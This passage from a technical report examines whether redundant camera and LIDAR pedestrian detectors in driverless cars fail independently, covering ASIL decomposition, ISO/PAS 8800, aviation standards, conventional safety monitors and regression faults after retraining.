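Developers could measure an upper limit on the share of coincident failures instead of assuming a value. A loose limit takes far less data than proof of independence. If developers found 300 camera failures and none coincided with a failure of the other subsystem, they could say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 1%. At one camera failure in 30,000 hours, however, finding 300 would still take nine million hours.

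Deliberately testing in difficult conditions could shorten the test driving. Suppose fog accounts for 1% of driving hours and nearly all coincident failures. Driving 90,000 hours in fog would then reveal as much about those failures as nine million hours of ordinary driving. But the developers must know that fog is the main cause. If low sun or an unusual vehicle caused most coincident failures, the fog test would miss them. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that used demanding routes to justify a specific reduction in test driving.

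Developers could also study milder errors, which happen more often. Both subsystems might detect thousands of pedestrians half a second late for every one they both miss completely. The late detections would provide a usable estimate of the correlation, but the complete misses might be more strongly correlated, especially if most occur in the worst weather.

Mobileye already tests components offline with data that customers' driver-assistance systems have collected over billions of miles. This helps test the camera subsystem, but few ordinary cars carry a LIDAR, so most of the data probably cannot show whether both subsystems would have failed. A fleet of driverless cars could provide that evidence. The Volkswagen ID. Buzz AD, which uses Mobileye's technology, has 13 cameras, nine LIDARs and five radars, according to Mobility Engineering's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033*.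 If 100,000 such cars each drove ten hours a day, they would accumulate nine million hours in nine days and 2.7 billion in a little over seven years, but they would already be carrying passengers by then.

### Driving on after losing a subsystem

Shashua also favours separate subsystems because the car can keep driving on one if the other fails. A car that needs all its sensors for a single model would have to stop immediately, which can be dangerous in a motorway lane.

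This benefit does not require failures to be nearly independent. Suppose mud covers the cameras and the car takes ten minutes to reach a safe place using radar and LIDAR. If that subsystem fails once in 30,000 hours, the chance of a failure in those ten minutes is one in 180,000. Even if the mud made a failure a hundred times as likely, the chance would be only one in 1,800.

*The Safety Shell* (2023) proposes an architecture for handling functional insufficiencies. Its simulations also suggest that an extra channel can keep a car moving, since adding a third one clearly improved availability despite that channel's own limitations.

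To benefit in this way, the car has to recognise which subsystem has failed. This is fairly easy when mud blocks a lens, but much harder when both subsystems appear to be working normally and disagree, because there is no third channel to break the tie.

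## What safety standards credit and what retraining changes

Under Mobileye's argument, redundancy would reduce the hours of testing. ISO 26262 instead lets a developer build each redundant part to a lower ASIL, with less demanding development measures, if the parts are sufficiently independent. That independence is hard to show for learned components, and retraining one of them can undo it.

### Splitting one ASIL D requirement

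Developers set the ASIL for the requirement that a car must brake for a pedestrian in its path from three ratings: how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how hard it would be for anyone to prevent it. In the table that *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) reproduces, only the worst rating on all three gives ASIL D, and one step down on any one of them gives ASIL C. A driverless car on streets where people often cross could plausibly get the worst rating on all three.

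ASIL decomposition then works as follows:

1. The developer replaces the requirement with two redundant ones, each of which would achieve the safety goal by itself.
2. The developer assigns them to two separate elements, such as two detectors.
3. Each requirement drops from ASIL D to ASIL B. Engineers write this as B(D), with the original level in brackets.
4. The developer analyses dependent failures, looking for any single cause that could defeat both elements and any failure of one that could spread to the other.
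5. The developer removes those causes or brings them under control. Otherwise, both requirements go back to ASIL D, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains.

The first step restricts the choice of voter. If each detector has to achieve the goal alone, the car must brake when either one reports a pedestrian. If the voter required both reports, a single miss would defeat the goal, so the requirement could not be split between the detectors. But braking on either report makes it harder to ensure that the car does not brake hard for no reason. Either detector can violate that second requirement by itself, so both have to meet it at its full level.

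Identical copies of a network do not qualify for ASIL decomposition. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), whose authors helped to develop the standard, explains that the method addresses systematic failures and does not lower the level for random hardware failures. Running two copies on two processors protects against a random hardware failure, such as a broken processor, but the copies share every learned blind spot. Both therefore keep ASIL D. The paper also reports that companies have applied the method in different ways, some of them inconsistent with its intent.

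Eckhardt and Lee's model implies that practically every pair of detectors has dependent failures, if "dependent" means any departure from the product rule. An assessor therefore has to judge how much dependence to accept.

Decomposition also doesn't cover many of the most important failures. ISO states that this part of the standard does not address the nominal performance of electronic systems. Both detectors could therefore meet their B(D) requirements and still miss the crouching man, because such a miss is a functional insufficiency.

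*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) points out that the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 assumes faults occur independently of the driving situation, whereas performance limits usually appear only in particular situations. Fog does not make a wire more likely to break, but it can make a camera network fail when driving is already dangerous. Rating the network's failure separately from the situation therefore underestimates the risk.

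### Two pedestrian detectors in front of an assessor

Suppose a developer wants to split the braking requirement over two detectors. The first proposal is an N-version pair, with two camera networks from different teams. The second pairs a camera network with a LIDAR network. An assessor could raise these shared causes:

| Possible shared cause | Two camera networks | Camera and LIDAR networks |
|---|---|---|
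| Sensor | Mud or glare on a single camera | Slush over the front of the car |
| Computer | One processor, power supply or clock | The same |
| Training data | The same public images or pretrained weights | Recordings from the same drives |
| Labels | Common labelling rules | Labels copied from the images to the LIDAR data |
| Software tools | The same training framework or compiler | The same |
| Requirement | A definition that leaves out wheelchair users | The same |
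| Calibration | An error in the shared camera's position | A misplaced target used to align both sensors |
| Scene | Darkness, fog, a person who is mostly hidden | Fog, a person who is mostly hidden |

The N-version pair has a problem with the first row if both networks use one camera, because that camera is not redundant and has to meet ASIL D itself. A second camera would solve this but would not help in the dark. The camera and LIDAR pair has the better case, if someone labelled the LIDAR data separately from the camera data.

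A developer can address the computer row by adding hardware. Addressing the rows on data and labels requires records that suppliers may not have kept. For example, the stop-sign detector in Hawkins's worked example of ISO/PAS 8800 starts from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, which saves training effort. This is reasonable for one detector, but if both detectors in a pair started from that network, an assessor would have good reason to doubt their independence. No design can eliminate the problem in the last row, so a developer can only measure how often both detectors fail in such scenes.

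Practitioners already divide requirements this way. In the interview study *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), one engineer described running several algorithms and sensors in parallel so that it is "very unlikely that all of them would miss this pedestrian". The engineer saw this as a way to get reasonable requirements for each component, but they are reasonable only if someone checks that a simultaneous miss is in fact very unlikely.

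A proposal for driverless freight trains would make that check compulsory. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) conclude that a single sensor with a neural network cannot achieve a hazard rate low enough for the third of the four safety integrity levels. They suggest two channels, either one learned and one conventional or two with differently trained networks. They say a statistical test must verify in both cases that the channels fail independently.

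A test for independent failures can expose strong dependence, as Knight and Leveson's did, but passing it is weaker evidence of independence. If two detectors each miss 1% of 10,000 pedestrians and their misses are independent, they will both miss the same pedestrian once on average. A test can hardly distinguish that from a true average of two, which would double the failure rate of a system that fails only when both detectors miss.

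### Redundancy in the newer standards for AI

Neither of the two main documents on AI and functional safety sets a fixed credit for diversity in its publicly readable text. ISO writes in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800:2024 that, because applications vary so much and the technology changes so fast, "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk. The document is meant to help developers build a safety argument for each project. One clause gives examples of architectural and development measures, and an annex of about 15 pages covers them further, but the annex is informative, so it contains guidance and no requirements.

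According to Hawkins's summary of the requirements, developers must define sufficient measures, which can be architectural, part of the development process or both, and must argue that their chosen combination is effective. Redundancy is therefore one option among several, and it receives as much credit as the developer's evidence can support.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts what its introduction calls "architectural redundancy patterns" from ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that covers all industries. The report's clause titled "Redundancy, ensemble concepts and diversity" takes up about one of its 73 pages. The certification company Nemko notes that a technical report gives guidance and sets no mandatory requirements. TR 5469 was still a step forward because, by its own account, established functional safety standards did not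 cover AI, and some explicitly prohibited it.

Both documents are slowly being replaced. ISO/IEC registered a successor to the technical report, the specification TS 22440, in May 2024. The part with examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's schedule. The part of ISO 26262 on decomposition dates from 2018, and its revision was still a working draft in spring 2026. Developers in late 2026 were therefore most likely still using the 2018 standard and the 2024 technical report.

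### Why aviation is more cautious

Aviation has a longer history with N-version software but gives it less credit. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, from the European regulator EASA, recognises DO-178C as guidance for airborne software, although applicants may propose another method. Törngren and colleagues report that the previous edition, DO-178B, discouraged N-version programming as a primary means of achieving reliability because its effects are very hard to quantify. The experiments show this difficulty, as estimates of the benefit of voting range from fourfold to thirtyfold for a single set of programs.

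The guidance for whole aircraft systems gives more credit for independence. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) includes a simplified extract from the standard ARP4754A, which grades development from A, the strictest, to E. If a failure could be catastrophic, a single item needs level A. Two independent items can instead both have level B, or one can have level A and the other a level as low as C.

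Each component in a redundant pair can therefore drop one level in an aircraft but two in a car, from D to B. The two scales do not match, so this does not prove that the rule for cars is more lenient. But it does mean that more of the original rigour depends on the analysis of independence in a car.

Pothon also describes how strict the requirements for independence can be for software tools such as code generators. The tools need separate developers and development processes, and may need different technical approaches. They cannot share code libraries, and even writing both in the same language may disqualify them, since they would then rely on the same compiler. By that standard, two detectors trained with the same deep-learning framework would not count as dissimilar. This is one expert's reading, and an industry forum failed to agree on the subject. Pothon also warns against treating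 tools and airborne software alike.

### A conventional monitor that carries the ASIL

A developer can avoid much of this by giving the safety requirement to a simpler program, written without machine learning, that monitors the learned component and takes over when it detects danger. The monitor carries the full ASIL, and the learned component can have a lower one. A well-known example is the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller replaces a complex one whenever the system is about to leave a safe range.

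In Törngren and colleagues' design for automated cars, the main channel drives and a supervisor with its own sensors checks it. The supervisor looks for reported errors and for signs of trouble such as a car that is not following its planned path. It also estimates the risk R over the next few seconds from the surroundings m that it observes, and the situation counts as safe only while

R(m, Δt) < R_max

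Here Δt is a reasonable time to react and R_max is the highest acceptable risk. If the main channel has not dealt with an excessive risk, the supervisor takes control and performs a safe manoeuvre.

A supervisor written in conventional code is easier to check than a second neural network, because engineers can review it line by line and its behaviour is predictable enough to test thoroughly. It also works differently from the main network, so the two are less likely to fail on the same inputs.

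*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) formalizes this benefit for a safety layer that runs beside learned perception and can receive information from it. In its model, a failure of the learned detector alone has zero probability of causing a failure later in the system, but only if the functions are independent, so that information from one module cannot carry its faults into another. The guarantee does not cover subsystems that the safety layer neither monitors nor controls.

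A monitor is the better choice when engineers can define safe behaviour by a rule that needs no object recognition, such as a speed limit or a minimum distance from anything solid. It also suits a car that can quickly reach a safe state. Stopping is simple at low speed on private land, but Törngren and colleagues point out that it can be dangerous in a tunnel or in the fast lane of a motorway. There, the supervisor has to plan a way to the roadside, so the supervisor is more complex and harder to verify.

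Perception is the hardest case because, to check a detector that reports an empty road, the monitor must determine whether the road is empty, which is the detector's own job. The risk estimate above depends on m, so if the monitor also misses a pedestrian the detector missed, the calculated risk stays low. Törngren and colleagues assign hardware faults and systematic faults in the main channel to the supervisor, but leave performance limits for further investigation. They expect that simpler, more defensive perception could catch some missed objects while also causing false alarms.

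A hypothetical monitor illustrates the size of that drawback. It uses LIDAR to detect any solid object in the car's path and brakes at the last possible moment. At 48 km/h, Vassilev and colleagues' formula gives a braking distance of about 12 metres on dry asphalt and 37 metres on wet. If the monitor needs 0.2 seconds to act, it has to trigger braking when the object is about 15 metres away on a dry road or 40 metres away on a wet one. A monitor that always assumes a wet road will brake for a plastic bag 40 metres ahead, and for a pedestrian who would have been clear of the road long before the car arrived. If it always assumes a dry road, it will brake too late in the rain and hit people.

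Freight trains allow a compromise in which one channel uses conventional image processing to do the same job as a learned channel, as in Gleirscher and colleagues' two-channel design. When both channels report an obstacle, the voter uses the shorter distance, and when they disagree for some time, it reports a fault. Rails make this easier because the software knows in advance where the train will go and which part of the image to search. A car's path is much less certain, and so are the objects that might enter it.

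### Regression faults

The arguments so far concern a fixed pair of components, but developers retrain detectors to correct mistakes and cover new roads. In conventional software, a regression is a function that stops working after a change elsewhere in the program. In the TIGARS project, Bloomfield and colleagues found the equivalent in retrained networks, which got some inputs wrong that they had handled correctly before. They called this a regression fault.

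Their network detected computer attacks rather than driving a car. It classified network sessions from the public CICIDS2017 dataset as clean or as attacks. The team trained it on 40% of roughly a million sessions, retrained it with another 40% added, and tested both versions on the remaining 170,603. Accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the retrained network misclassified 784 sessions that the first version had classified correctly.

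The 784 sessions that the first version got right and the second got wrong are less than 0.5% of the test set. By the rounded accuracies, the first version made about 3,900 errors and the second about 1,700, so retraining must have corrected about 3,000 errors, and nearly half of the second version's errors were new. An engineer who looked only at the accuracy would have seen a clear improvement but not the new errors.

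Retraining that removes more errors than it introduces is probably worthwhile for a single network, unless the new errors are more dangerous than the old ones. For a redundant pair, it also matters whether the new errors overlap with the other network's. Suppose a LIDAR network sometimes misses people in black coats, and a camera network detects most of them in daylight. The camera network often mistakes black rubbish bags for people, so its developers retrain it with thousands of pictures of bags. It now makes fewer false detections and misses fewer people overall, but it misses some people in black coats whom it would previously have detected, so both networks are more likely to miss the same person.

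| Misses among 100,000 pedestrians | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network | 2,300 | 1,000 |
| LIDAR network | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both networks | 50 | 100 |

The camera network misses fewer than half as many people as before, and yet the car overlooks twice as many. In this invented case, retraining corrected 30 of the 50 joint misses but created 80 new ones. In general,

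change in joint misses = new camera misses that the LIDAR shares − corrected camera misses that the LIDAR shares

If the camera's new misses occurred at random, only about 1% of them would coincide with a LIDAR miss, and the update would almost certainly help. The update can do harm when the new misses cluster where the LIDAR is weak. Bloomfield and colleagues raise this possibility for a camera and a LIDAR but did not study it, and they write that their observations give no grounds for ruling it out. They did find regression faults within groups of networks, even though retraining improved the groups' average performance, and they know of no theory that guarantees a net benefit.

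### What to test again after an update

ISO/IEC warns that continuous improvement undermines verification, because the component's behaviour drifts from what the developers tested. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment. For a redundant system, revalidation has to cover more than the changed version.

Developers should first compare the old and new versions case by case and examine every dangerous regression. They should then repeat the comparison with the other channel included, mainly to see how the number of joint misses has changed. If the company has kept synchronised recordings from both sensors, only the camera network has to run again, because the LIDAR network's outputs have not changed.

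The analysis of dependent failures may also need revision after retraining. Suppose a car hits a wheelchair user whom both detectors missed, and both teams respond by adding the same new pictures with the same labels. Each detector improves, but the two now share more training data. Their training data also becomes less independent if one team saves money by using the other channel's network to label its images.

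Anything that uses the updated network's output also needs testing. Retraining can shift the confidence scores, so a threshold in the voter or monitor that suited the old version may reject correct detections from the new one. An engineer in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* observed that changing one learned model can drastically change other parts of the system.

Rerunning the tests in a simulator after retraining can mislead. The simulator that the TIGARS team used for its golf cart could not keep up with real time, and its timing varied from run to run. The same test could therefore give different results with unchanged software, which makes it hard to tell whether retraining or the simulator caused a new failure.

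Even careful retesting cannot find very rare regressions. If a subsystem fails once in 30,000 hours, as in the calculation for Mobileye, showing that an updated version is as reliable takes another 90,000 failure-free hours. A limit on coincident failures measured with the old version also may not hold for the new one.

### The TIGARS recommendations

The TIGARS team turned its findings into five recommendations, which the University of York also publishes as Bloomfield and colleagues' guidance for cars. The amount of measurement supporting each recommendation varies considerably.

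| Recommendation | Supporting measurements |
|---|---|
| Plan diversity as part of a wider safety strategy, and weigh it against added complexity and openness to attack | Good for conventional software; none for the trade-off |
| Use diversity to rely less on any one learned component, but do not assume independent failures; for example, use sensors from different manufacturers | Strong against assuming independence; none for different manufacturers |
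| Vary the software tools, models and training data, and keep the test team separate from the developers | Some for models and data; none for tools or test teams |
| Consider dividing the driving task by type of difficulty, and evaluate groups of networks and voting | Early tests with a model car and with network-attack data |
| Check for regression faults after retraining | A count on network-attack data; none for driving |

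Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's and van der Meulen and Revilla's support the first recommendation. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude from them that adding a diverse version makes failure ten to a hundred times less likely on average. They give no such figure for learned components. They also did not measure how much a second network or sensor adds to complexity or to the opportunities for an attacker, although their recommendation asks developers to weigh both.

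For the fourth recommendation, Bloomfield and colleagues tested a sequence of networks on the attack data and reported significant benefits over a single network. But only one network in the sequence decides each case, so the result does not show how well networks can correct one another. Aldomà and colleagues later built a similar sequence for traffic signs.

Developers could fill the gap behind the fifth recommendation more easily than the other gaps. They would need two successive releases of a camera detector, one LIDAR detector, and one set of labelled recordings from both sensors. A company that updates its cars probably already has all of these.
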